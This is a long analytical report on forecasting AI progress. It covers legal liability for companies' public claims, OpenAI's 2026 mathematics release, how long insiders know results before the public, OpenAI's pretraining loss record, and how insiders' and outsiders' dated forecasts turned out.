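| Podcast remark | Investors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), if it concerns trading in the company's securities | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors, made knowingly or recklessly |
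| Company blog | The same, plus the Federal Trade Commission if it misleads customers about a product | For the trade commission, a misleading claim that matters to buyers, with no need to prove intent |
| Policy submission to a federal agency | Federal prosecutors | A false statement that matters to the decision, made knowingly and wilfully |
| Share-sale filing (S-1) | Investors who buy the shares, and the SEC | A false statement or omission that matters to investors, with no need to prove the company's intent |

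An honest forecast that turns out wrong is generally legal in all four settings, so the ranking matters most for claims about the present. In *Omnicare* (2015), a case about a share-sale filing, the US Supreme Court ruled that a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out wrong. But a company can still be liable if leaving out facts about the basis for its opinion makes the opinion misleading. An executive who predicts automated research by 2028 is safe if the prediction is sincere, but would have a weaker defense if a filing included the prediction and left out that the company's own research team had just told them it was impossible.

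A 1995 law also protects forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, if the company already reports to the SEC. The law excludes initial public offerings, so it doesn't protect a forecast in an S-1 like Anthropic's, although courts may still take warnings into account. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that, under the rule that covers podcasts and blogs, private investors can't sue a company for pure silence, only for silence that makes something the company said misleading.

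In March 2024, two small investment firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid a combined $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had exaggerated their use of AI. The charges concerned what the firms were already doing, which the SEC could check, rather than predictions about AI.

Lawyers who fear lawsuits over missing warnings will include many warnings in a filing, so ranking statements by cost doesn't rank them by accuracy. When Anthropic wrote in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for accelerated progress, the word "may" protected the company whether or not acceleration was likely. The filing's definitions and revenue figures deserve more weight than its statements about what may happen.

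California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most powerful AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. It exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with annual revenue above $500 million, at most 0.2% of a year's revenue.

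SB 53 would therefore cover a false claim that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon, but usually not a false claim that AI will soon do all of a company's research. It also requires large developers to regularly send the state's emergency office summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. A company that redacts a document it publishes under the law must describe, as far as it safely can, what kind of information it removed and why. That at least lets outsiders tell whether the company is protecting a trade secret or public safety.

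### OpenAI's October 2026 mathematics release

Outsiders could not check OpenAI's September claim about 100 open problems when the company made it, because they could not examine the solutions. The claim became checkable on October 6, when OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the problems, or about 234, and special cases of another 27%. The September figure turned out to be on the low side, although the model had two more weeks to work.

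OpenAI chose what to publish partly on outside advice. It had approached several mathematicians about setting up an advisory board, but they instead formed an independent, unpaid group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI). More than 600 people answered AGMAI's request for views. Its *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) first asks labs to stop testing advanced problems on private models. For labs that continue, it recommends publishing the prompts, time and cost for every result, how they chose the problems, and how many comparable ones the model failed to solve. It also strongly advises against using the results as marketing.

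OpenAI said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on these recommendations. It gave the number of problems attempted, about 4,000, and warned that some papers might contain errors, according to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI releases findings on hundreds of math problems* (2026).

The 372 results amount to about 9% of the 4,000 problems OpenAI tried, and the full solutions to about 6%. A mathematician who gives the model more problems from a similar list should therefore expect it to fail on about nine out of ten. If OpenAI had tried only 500 problems, the same results would show that the model makes progress on most of the problems it is given. The results would be equally important to mathematics in both cases, but they would support very different forecasts.

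Earlier announcements show that the rate can mislead when the list of problems is unclear. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI had previously announced a success rate of 45%. In August, OpenAI had presented solutions to ten problems, and theHigherGeometer (2026), a Mastodon user, passed on a rumour that the company had tried about 500 to get them, which would be a rate of 2%. In date order, the rates are 2%, 45% and 9%, more likely because OpenAI used different lists than because its models improved sharply and then got much worse. Outsiders can't extrapolate a trend until a lab runs successive models on the same list.

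Failed attempts also add to the cost. OpenAI reported that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of its ChatGPT Pro service, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts used as much computing as successful ones, each success took about 32 hours including failures, or $1,100 to $11,000. That is still cheap for an open problem, but about eleven times the figure OpenAI reported.

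More attempts also mean more chances for a wrong proof to look right. Suppose 1% of the model's failures had produced a flawed paper that OpenAI's checks missed. With 4,000 problems tried, about 37 of the 372 results would be wrong. If OpenAI had tried only 400 problems and announced the same number of results, fewer than one would be. The number of errors found so far is much smaller than 37. OpenAI withdrew three papers within a day, and Leech and colleagues counted 14 others that needed repairs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error in one of the three also broke the construction that the other two relied on. Because papers that build on each other can fail together, the 722 papers are not all independent successes.

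Computer-checked proofs reduce this risk. About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof, according to *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who use the language. None of the three withdrawn papers had any. Lean code is important evidence for a result, but not a guarantee. Lean has had a bug of the kind that can let a false proof pass, and AI-written code needs some tests first, which nobody had yet run systematically on OpenAI's papers. One such test is whether the code states the theorem that the paper announces. According to a Xena passage quoted by theHigherGeometer, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, and OpenAI never claimed that it did. For example, the code for a paper on an algebra conjecture that had been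 open since 1960 proves an intermediate result instead.

The release gives outsiders much less to check about how the model found the proofs. OpenAI said that most results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*), but it released the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for only ten. Nobody outside the company could run the model when OpenAI released the papers, so the claims about the single prompt and the three hours rest mainly on the company's word. Those details matter more to a forecaster than any individual theorem because they determine how many more problems OpenAI could solve just by spending more on computing.

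## What insiders know before the public does

OpenAI's staff could run the company's mathematics model in September 2026, weeks before outsiders could read most of its proofs. This head start is an information lead, the number of months insiders know something before well-connected outsiders do. The lead limits how far ahead private knowledge can improve a forecast.

### The 2.5-month estimate

In a May 2026 essay written with Anders, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, compared the private information an AI company's employees normally get with knowledge of the future. His median guess is that getting that information would be as valuable to him as learning now everything he will know in 2.5 months.

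Shlegeris estimated this figure by thinking through what insiders know. He also asked some company staff for their own guesses, and the median was similar to his. He isn't very sure of the figure and would like someone to run a proper survey. The agreement is some evidence for the figure, but staff may lose track of which secrets have leaked, and Shlegeris has to guess at those that haven't.

The figure also needs adjusting before anyone uses it to forecast progress. Shlegeris talks to lab researchers all the time and hears rumours, so someone who relies on newspapers and published benchmarks is further behind than he is. He also values information by how much it helps him make AI go well, which depends on much more than the speed of progress.

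Shlegeris considers what insiders know about safety practice, model capabilities and algorithms, and thinks the safety knowledge matters most. Staff know how companies shape a model's character, how they combine safety training with reinforcement learning, and how colleagues react when a model misbehaves. After learning such things, some employees he knows moderately changed their views on the risk of misaligned AI, though others found little reason to. Very little of this helps anyone predict when AI will automate research. If insiders' advantage is largest on safety, their lead on capabilities alone over someone as well connected as Shlegeris is probably shorter than 2.5 months.

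He ranks algorithms last, because developers who publish their models' weights stay fairly close behind the leading companies despite having less compute and worse data. He concedes that this comparison makes these developers look better than they are, since they probably trained partly on the leading models' output.

An employee also sees mainly one company. Shlegeris points out that the interesting secret may be at a competitor, and says he often hears gossip about one lab from friends at another.

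### Long leads and surprised insiders

Insiders' information lead over the public has varied a great deal. The first three cases in the table come from Buck and Anders, and the other two from OpenAI's 2026 announcements.

| What insiders knew | When they could know it | When the public learned | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| How strong GPT-4 was after pretraining | August 2022 | March 2023 | about 7 months |
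| The work that led to o1 | November 2023 or earlier | September 2024 | about 10 months |
| Test results for Claude Mythos Preview | When Anthropic's staff began using it | One month later | 1 month |
| The faster fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss | February 2026 or earlier | November 2026 | at least 9 months |
| The model that solved over 100 open mathematics problems | After August 28, 2026 | September 21, 2026 | under 1 month |

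An average of these cases would be unreliable, because people remember long secrets better than short ones and the cases leave out secrets that companies still keep. The two shortest leads, both from 2026, fit Shlegeris's view that competition now pushes companies to show their models sooner.

Some secrets concern training methods. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them in March 2022. The laws describe how to divide a fixed amount of compute between a bigger model and more training text. DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 1.4 trillion tokens of text (words or pieces of words), beat its earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens and took roughly the same compute to train. Someone who knew this in 2021 could have forecast better models in 2022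 without assuming any extra spending.

Insiders can also know that something doesn't work. Shlegeris thinks OpenAI's staff learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on long agent tasks would not be enough for massive gains. At least one published scenario of rapid progress depended partly on such gains. Companies have little reason to announce such disappointments, so a forecaster who relies only on their public claims will miss them.

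Insiders can also be wrong about what others know. Shlegeris has heard that OpenAI, while keeping its work on reasoning models secret, incorrectly assumed that rival companies already knew the method. ChatGPT's popularity in late 2022 surprised even the people who built it, though they knew what the model could do. DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model released in December 2024, was much better than most people expected, including staff at American AI companies.

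### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

In December 2024, Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleague Benedikt Ströbl argued that journalists and the public defer too much to insiders. They accepted that insiders know how unreleased models perform. But because several companies are close to the state of the art, and some publish their weights and methods, the three put this advantage at a few months at most, which is minor in a three-year forecast. Shlegeris gave nearly the same estimate a year and a half later.

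Narayanan and Kapoor's sharper claim is that outsiders overestimate what companies are hiding. Insiders had long hinted that the public would think differently if it knew what they knew, but the two wrote that the whistleblowers who did come forward were mostly relying on the same speculation as everyone else. They also did not see technical expertise as a strong reason to trust company staff, since universities have as much of it and business and social factors shape AI's course at least as strongly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they extended this last point, arguing that AI will spread through the economy over decades, however fast the models improve. A lab's unpublished test results are little help in predicting that spread.

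Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that insiders had been guessing when they promised for years that larger models would keep improving. Their main evidence was how suddenly the insiders' message changed. In November 2024, news organisations reported that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all run into trouble with their next models, and prominent insiders soon began to say that the field needed new ideas.

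OpenAI's later disclosures point to a different explanation. Mowshowitz reads the company's loss record as showing little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception. Staff with access to the figures could see this flat stretch as it happened. Altman responded to the reports of November 2024 by posting "there is no wall", and a month later OpenAI announced o3, whose FrontierMath score jumped. The reporters were right about pretraining and Altman was right about capabilities, but outsiders could not easily reconcile the two without o3's results. Narayanan and Kapoor had noted that letting models compute for longer before answering could bring rapid short-term gains, so outsiders could foresee the direction of progress but not the size of the jump.

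The best reply to their argument about three-year forecasts is that learning of a new method a few months early can matter years ahead. But part of their case still holds, because Altman's four words did not tell the public which method OpenAI knew was working, or how well.

Outsiders with access to a lab's files have found something similar. Anthropic said it redacted parts of METR's October assessment to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. Such caution is harder to explain if Narayanan and Kapoor are right, though companies also redact harmless things. But the evidence did not settle how much AI was speeding up research. The Anthropic researchers who produced it, like METR's researchers, were still very unsure how to interpret it.

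### What a short lead is worth

If time horizons double every four months, a 2.5-month lead lets insiders see models with horizons about 1.5 times (2^(2.5/4)) as long as those of the best public models. With a seven-month doubling time, the factor is about 1.3. Both differences are much smaller than METR's uncertainty about the time horizon of a single strong model.

A lead also loses value with distance. Suppose a forecast's errors build up from random surprises, spread evenly over the months ahead. The typical error then grows with the square root of the time, T, and an insider with a lead of L months has already seen the first L months of surprises. The lead removes this share of the error:

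share removed = 1 − √((T − L) / T)

| Months ahead (T) | Error removed by a 2.5-month lead | Error removed by a 7-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59% | 100% |
| 6 | 24% | 100% |
| 12 | 11% | 35% |
| 24 | 5% | 16% |
| 48 | 3% | 8% |

Even if insiders learned of results as far ahead of the public as they did with GPT-4, that early knowledge would remove only about a sixth of the error in a two-year forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor's point about three-year forecasts therefore holds as long as insiders know only the next few results.

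Insiders' knowledge is more useful than an early look at the next model if it tells them something about the rate of progress. Over two years, time horizons grow 64-fold if they double every four months and about 11-fold if they double every seven. That sixfold gap is far larger than the factor of 1.5 that an early look at the next model provides. The early look also does little to show which rate is right, because the two forecasts are only 20% apart after 2.5 months. Insiders learn about the rate mainly by knowing why results have changed, for example that engineers have fixed a fault that had held back training for two years.

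### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's loss record is the clearest recent case of private information that bears on the rate. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure with the sentence "I really like chocolate". A model reads "I really like" and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The tester looks up the probability the model gave to "chocolate", does the same for the other tokens in the text, and averages the negative natural logarithms:

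loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

If the model gave 50% to "really", 80% to "like" and 25% to "chocolate", the loss is (0.69 + 0.22 + 1.39) / 3, or about 0.77. OpenAI calls this number log-perplexity.

Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives the typical probability a model assigns to the correct token. GPT-3.5's loss of 0.99 corresponds to 37%, GPT-4's 0.91 to 40%, and a loss of 0.70 to 50%. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI reported that a model with a loss of about 0.76, or 47%, began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. This suggests that small changes in loss can accompany large changes in what a model can do.

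Cotra and Denain found a roughly sevenfold speed-up in OpenAI's record, beginning in February 2026. OpenAI had tested all 13 models in the record on the same sample of its own code, which the models had not seen in training. Cotra and Denain plotted the models by release date, but a company knows a model's loss before release, so OpenAI's staff must have noticed the change before February. The public got the numbers on November 22.

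The table shows how long the loss would take to fall from 0.76 to 0.70, the nearer end of the range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities.

| Yearly fall in loss | Where the figure comes from | Time from 0.76 to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.022 | METR's line for 2022 to 2025 | 2.7 years |
| 0.06 | average from GPT-3.5 to the 0.76 model, roughly four years | 1 year |
| 0.156 | METR's line since February 2026 | under 5 months |

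Which row to use depends on why the loss fell. gw thinks public information largely explains the bend, partly because Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026, nicknamed Spud, as two years of research paying off at once. gw estimates that five or six months passed between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders usually estimate that a very large training run takes three to four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its pretraining, apply the accumulated research and then use spare compute to scale up. gw doesn't claim this explanation is certain, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default. If it is true, part of the steep fall is a one-time recovery, and the pace should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

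Two other pieces of evidence support the recovery explanation. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-5.5, released during the steep part of the curve, scored about the same as GPT-4.5, released a year or so earlier, so OpenAI's main models were only returning to a level the company had already reached. The second piece is the Anthropic loss curve that Kaplan published. According to METR, as reported in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had already been falling while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies used different test data, so their curves cannot be compared directly.

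METR's estimate of the speed-up is imprecise, ranging from four to ten times depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll. Mowshowitz is also concerned that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. GPT-4o and its successors use a larger vocabulary than GPT-4, so they can cover the same text with fewer, longer tokens, each of which is harder to predict. If a model's total surprise over a text is 900 units, its loss is 0.90 when the text is split into 1,000 tokens and about 0.95 when it is split into 950, although the model has predicted the text equally well. Without a correction, improvements between GPT-4 and GPT-4o would look smaller than they were, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. The change cannot explain the drop during 2026, because OpenAI had switched vocabularies two years earlier.

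OpenAI's staff know how much compute each model on the curve used, which outsiders don't. Raschka would like to see that comparison plotted. If a burst of spending caused most of the fall in loss, the price of chips will limit how long the fall lasts, but better algorithms could keep lowering the loss. Staff also know how the next runs are going. OpenAI's chart includes an unreleased model with a lower loss than GPT-6.2, though Cotra and Denain left that model out of their fit. Pachocki's forecast of a pretraining avalanche rests on this inside knowledge, so it deserves more weight than it would if he had based it only on the public chart.

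### Why other measures show no break

Pretraining loss measures only the first stage of training. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. If those scores are on the scale of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where the best models gain about 16.6 points a year, the 22-point difference equals about 16 months of progress. A researcher who followed only the loss curve in 2024 would have missed that year's most important change in AI.

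In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much of models' progress their loss does not capture. The paper used loss and release date to predict the index scores of 19 reasoning models with public weights, released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with equal loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, about half (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year by which the best open models improved. The result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web text instead of code, which weakens Toby Ord's criticism that OpenAI's test favours newer models because their training concentrates more on code. Ivanov is unsure whether the finding applies to closed models.

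METR expected the faster fall in loss to show up in capability scores as well. Techkoll reports that neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own index has a matching break. If falling loss supplied half of OpenAI's yearly gains before 2026, as it did for Ivanov's open models, and everything else continued at the old pace, a sevenfold faster fall would make overall progress four times as fast, which would clearly show in the scores. If falling loss supplied only a tenth of the gains, overall progress would be 1.6 times as fast, which might not be visible in nine months of noisy scores. Gains from reinforcement learning may also have slowed just as pretraining improved.

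On December 5, three METR researchers suggested another explanation in a note, a format that METR reviews less closely than its reports. They hypothesized that models differ in how well they use a long stretch of output, such as extended reasoning, to produce a better answer. Under this hypothesis, progress on that skill can raise benchmark scores while loss barely changes, and OpenAI's models have relied on the skill and on lower loss in different proportions over time.

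Outsiders who relied on capability scores were therefore at less of a disadvantage from not seeing the loss curve than the sevenfold figure suggests. Insiders who could see it still had to guess what it meant. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's staff can forecast next year's loss better than anyone outside, but they have much weaker evidence for forecasting what a model with a loss of 0.70 will be able to do.

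### Bets on release dates

Private information can reach the public through betting. In December 2025, some bets on the date of OpenAI's next model release appeared to reflect inside knowledge. They were placed on Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on future events. Wired reported in February 2026 that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential company information on prediction markets. The data firm Unusual Whales told the magazine about an earlier case, in which 13 new accounts bet about $309,000 on the correct outcome in the 40 hours before OpenAI launched its web browser in October 2025.

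Well-timed bets may come from staff, but they may also come from gamblers who read press leaks or guess right. Still, people lose money when they bet wrong, so a bet can be better evidence than an interview. Suppose a market gives a 20% chance that a model will come out this week, and sudden bets from new accounts push the price to 70%. If the new price is right, the bets have a likelihood ratio of about 9, compared with 4 for the careful insiders in the earlier example.

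Insiders in these cases probably knew a few days before the public, and about an outcome the company controls almost completely. Release dates suit this kind of trading because the bets pay out quickly. Someone who knows that a research method has failed has less to gain from a bet that pays out in 2030, so forecasters should not expect prediction markets to reveal much about the longer-term pace of AI.

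### If companies hold back their best models

Buck and Anders expect insiders' information lead to shrink and then perhaps grow. OpenAI's lead over its competitors has narrowed since ChatGPT, so it probably can't keep a leading model to itself for seven months again without losing ground. But if one company's AI speeds up its research enough to put it safely ahead, that company will be under less pressure to release anything. It could use its best models internally and sell weaker ones.

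The gap could then grow quickly. If a company holds its best model back for eight months while time horizons double every four, its staff have a model with a time horizon four times as long as the public's. If automated research cuts the doubling time inside the company to two months, the same delay makes it 16 times as long. An outsider fitting a line to released models would not see that acceleration for eight months. Even if the lead stayed at 2.5 months, the faster doubling would raise the ratio from 1.5 to 2.4.

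Products can hide progress as well. Buck Shlegeris and Anders note that companies increasingly sell finished tools, such as coding and research agents, in which users can't always tell what the underlying model is doing. Rumours might also become scarce as companies grow more secretive, and Shlegeris depends on them for much of what he knows.

Rules can shorten insiders' lead over some people but not everyone. California's SB 53 requires reports on internally used models, but these go to a state office, so a forecaster may learn nothing from them. Published loss figures reach everyone, and Pachocki wants companies to adopt common limits on loss and not cross them until they can monitor their models well enough.

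Lorica notes Anthropic's warning that a cap on pretraining would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning and time to find better ways to train. Ivanov estimates that, if the open-weight result carries over, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Outsiders would then see a flat loss curve while the models kept improving, much as OpenAI's models did between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

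## How past forecasts by insiders and outsiders turned out

If insiders have information a few months before outsiders, their forecasts should be more accurate. Enough predictions have come due since 2024 to compare forecasts by company staff with those from survey panels and trend lines, but the sample is small and the people who compile the predictions select them in different ways.

Forecasts about code, mathematics and revenue can share one scale:

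delay ratio = time the event took / time the forecaster said it would take

If someone says something will take six months and it takes twelve, the ratio is 2. A ratio below 1 means the event came early. When a forecaster gave a range, the ratio uses the later end, which is generous to optimists. An event that still hasn't happened gets a minimum ratio, which rises every month.

### What the panels expected

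The 421 people who answered AI Digest's survey around the start of 2025 all forecast the same quantities for the end of that year. The last column of the table shows the progress the median respondent expected as a percentage of actual progress, so a figure under 100% means progress was faster than forecast.

| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result | Expected progress as a share of actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
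| RE-Bench (open-ended machine learning problems; 1 = human expert) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 207% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 52% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 73% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 96% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 66% |

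(The last column uses log-odds for the percentage scores and logarithms for revenue. Starting scores include o3 where it set the record.)

Respondents forecast progress almost exactly on two benchmarks, underestimated it on two, and overestimated it on SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI, many of them expected labs to optimize hard for that test, and labs did, but scores stopped near 81%. The cause isn't clear, since models had collectively solved 87% of the problems.

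The revenue forecast was the worst in money terms. It started from an outdated figure, OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Even with the correct total, the forecast would have been too low, because many respondents extrapolated two- to threefold annual growth, which gives at most $19.2 billion, and revenue actually grew 4.8-fold.

Respondents who expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030 scored slightly worse on their predictions for 2025 than other respondents, but the difference was too small to be meaningful.

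A more conventional group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), did worse. The nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a monthly survey of AI scientists, industry staff, economists and superforecasters. Todd has been a member since August 2025. The table adds two older surveys for comparison.

| Forecasters | Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters and experts in a 2022 tournament | Will AI win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025? | 2.3% and 8.6% chance | Gold-level score in July 2025 |
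| Over 1,000 published AI researchers, December 2024 | When will AI solve a problem like the Millennium Prize Problems? | About 2054 | September 2026 |
| Todd, on LEAP | Best FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Median LEAP expert, late 2025 | Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), 2026 | 14% | 33% within weeks |
| Most of LEAP | 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
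| LEAP superforecasters | Revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion annualized | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Most of LEAP | Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% | 5.7% |

Todd forecast 32%, which was higher than most panelists' forecasts. He also expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, a forecast with a delay ratio of about 0.2.

AI reached the forecast coding score even sooner. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of a survey that ran from November 20 to December 20, 2025, reports that the median expert expected AI to score 33% on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of tough programming problems, by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that the Hard set had only 15 problems, so 33% means solving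 five, and each additional problem solved adds almost seven points. Todd gives a higher figure for the benchmark, 53% by the end of 2025, which probably refers to a different set of problems.

Almost all outsiders expected AI's progress in mathematics to take years longer than it did. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the white paper that launched LEAP's results in November 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These seven problems are among the most famous in mathematics, and each carries a $1 million prize. Ten months later, AI solved the one on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluids. Todd had given a 7% chance of that happening by December 2027. He had expected a wider gap between hard problems with known answers, like FrontierMath's, and problems that need a new idea.

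Panels did better on the wider economy. Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and there have been none. LEAP's forecast for AI-assisted work was only a couple of percentage points too low.

### Panels against simple trend lines

The 2022 tournament is the best direct test of human judgment against extrapolation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how 169 experts and superforecasters did on the 38 of 172 questions that had come due. Individual forecasters did not beat an algorithm that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed nothing would change. The group's median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still didn't clearly beat the trend algorithm.

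That result is weaker evidence about AI than it seems. Most of the 38 questions concerned either slow-moving subjects, such as energy and weapons, or unlikely events that didn't happen, and assuming no change works well for those. But it would have been wrong on all four questions about AI benchmarks and the Olympiad. Superforecasters gave the actual outcomes of those four an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

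The same superforecasters were too optimistic about green technology. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the actual cost was $7.50. So their low forecasts for AI do not come from a general habit of doubting new technology.

Forecasters who followed AI trend lines closely were off by less, but in both directions. Cotra, who came third in the AI Digest survey, raised her forecast of the time horizon at the end of 2026 from 24 hours to more than 100 within seven weeks, after one surprising model. METR measured about 40 hours in November, so her first forecast was too low by a factor of about 1.7, and her second is too high by a factor of about 2.5 so far. These factors aren't final, because the year isn't over and METR has changed its tasks, but her correction was larger than the original error.

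### When AI wrote 90% of Anthropic's code

In March 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in "three to six months". He added that it "may" be writing essentially all code within twelve months. The second statement describes a possibility, so only the first is easy to mark as right or wrong.

Amodei did not say whose code he meant, and nobody can measure the AI share of all the world's code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, written seven months after the forecast, therefore took the most charitable reading, which is code that Anthropic's staff add to ("merge" into) the company's shared codebase.

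| Date | What the figure covers | AI's share |
|---|---|---|
| Before February 2025 | Code merged at Anthropic | Low single digits |
| September 2025 | Amodei's description, six months after the forecast | "70, 80, 90%" |
| October 2025 | Redwood Research's estimate of code merged at Anthropic | About 50% |
| May 2026 | Code merged at Anthropic | More than 80% |
| September 2026 | Code contributions at Anthropic | More than 90% |

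The share of merged code written by AI was therefore probably about half at most at the six-month deadline. A month later Amodei told Marc Benioff, the head of the software company Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, and journalists reported that statement. When Benioff asked whether he meant all of Anthropic's code, Amodei narrowed the claim to "many teams".

Redwood Research found that AI was writing 90% of the code on only a minority of Anthropic's teams. The company-wide figure might have come close to 90% if it included every script that an AI wrote and ran once, though few people would understand the forecast that way. The lack of a clear retraction troubled Redwood more than the missed forecast, and it concluded that outsiders should put little trust in Amodei's off-the-cuff remarks. But it believes specific claims in Anthropic's system cards, the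 technical documents published with each model, because more people check those.

Later announcements again made it unclear what was being measured. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, saying that Claude had written all of the 49 code changes he had submitted over two days. An OpenAI researcher who posts as Roon also no longer wrote any code. Both are heavy users of these tools, so their habits are weak evidence about the average engineer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the share of code written by Claude across the company at more than 80% as of May, but The Decoder covered the same publication under the headline *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*. According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in April that the share at his company was similar, but he included code that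 AI had only co-written.

The first official figure above 90% for the share of code written by Claude was for September 2026, and Anthropic published it that October in the filing for its share sale. LeMagIT reported it under the headline *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The date fits the earlier figures well, since a straight line on a log-odds scale from 50% in October 2025 to 80% in May 2026 reaches 90% in mid-September.

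Anthropic passed 90% between 14 and 18 months after Amodei spoke, a delay ratio of 2.3 to 3, or 3 to 4 if measured from 4.5 months, the middle of his range. Redwood Research, writing as a critic, had guessed that 90% would take 9 to 15 months, which was probably somewhat early too.

An outsider who doubted the forecast deserves modest credit. Redwood Research reads Amodei as having given about a 65% chance of success within six months, which leaves 35% for failure. An outsider who had given failure a 75% chance assigned it 2.1 times as much probability. Forecasters count each factor of two as one bit, so the outsider would have gained about 1.1 bits, close to the "little over 1 bit" that Redwood claims.

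The forecast is also a hard test of insiders, since a company controls few outcomes more than its own staff's use of its product. Reaching 90% meant less than many listeners had assumed. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI quadrupled their output, and the company thinks the real figure was somewhat lower.

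### Eleven dated claims

The first eight rows of the next table come from people who worked at AI companies when they spoke, and the last three from people who had left. Most of the wording comes from the yearly collections of AI predictions by the researcher Jessica Taylor, whose LessWrong username is jessicata. The table covers outcomes through December 5, 2026.

| Who and when | Claim | What would settle it | Outcome | Delay ratio |
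|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk (xAI), March 2024 | AI smarter than any single human by the end of 2025 | AI matches the best person at any mental task | Not yet | More than 1.5 |
| Sam Altman (OpenAI), January 2025 | AI agents join the workforce in 2025 | Agents visibly change companies' output | Clear at AI labs by spring 2026 | About 1.4, for AI labs only |
| Dario Amodei (Anthropic), March 2025 | AI writes 90% of code in 3 to 6 months | Share of code merged at Anthropic | Between May and September 2026 | 2.3 to 3 |
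| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), April 2025 | AI writes most code for Meta's AI work in 12 to 18 months | Meta's share of AI-written code | Window closed in October 2026; unscored | Unknown |
| Mustafa Suleyman (Microsoft), 2025 | Models act over "infinitely long" time horizons by the end of 2026 | No limit on task length | Horizon of about one work week | Open, almost certainly above 1 |
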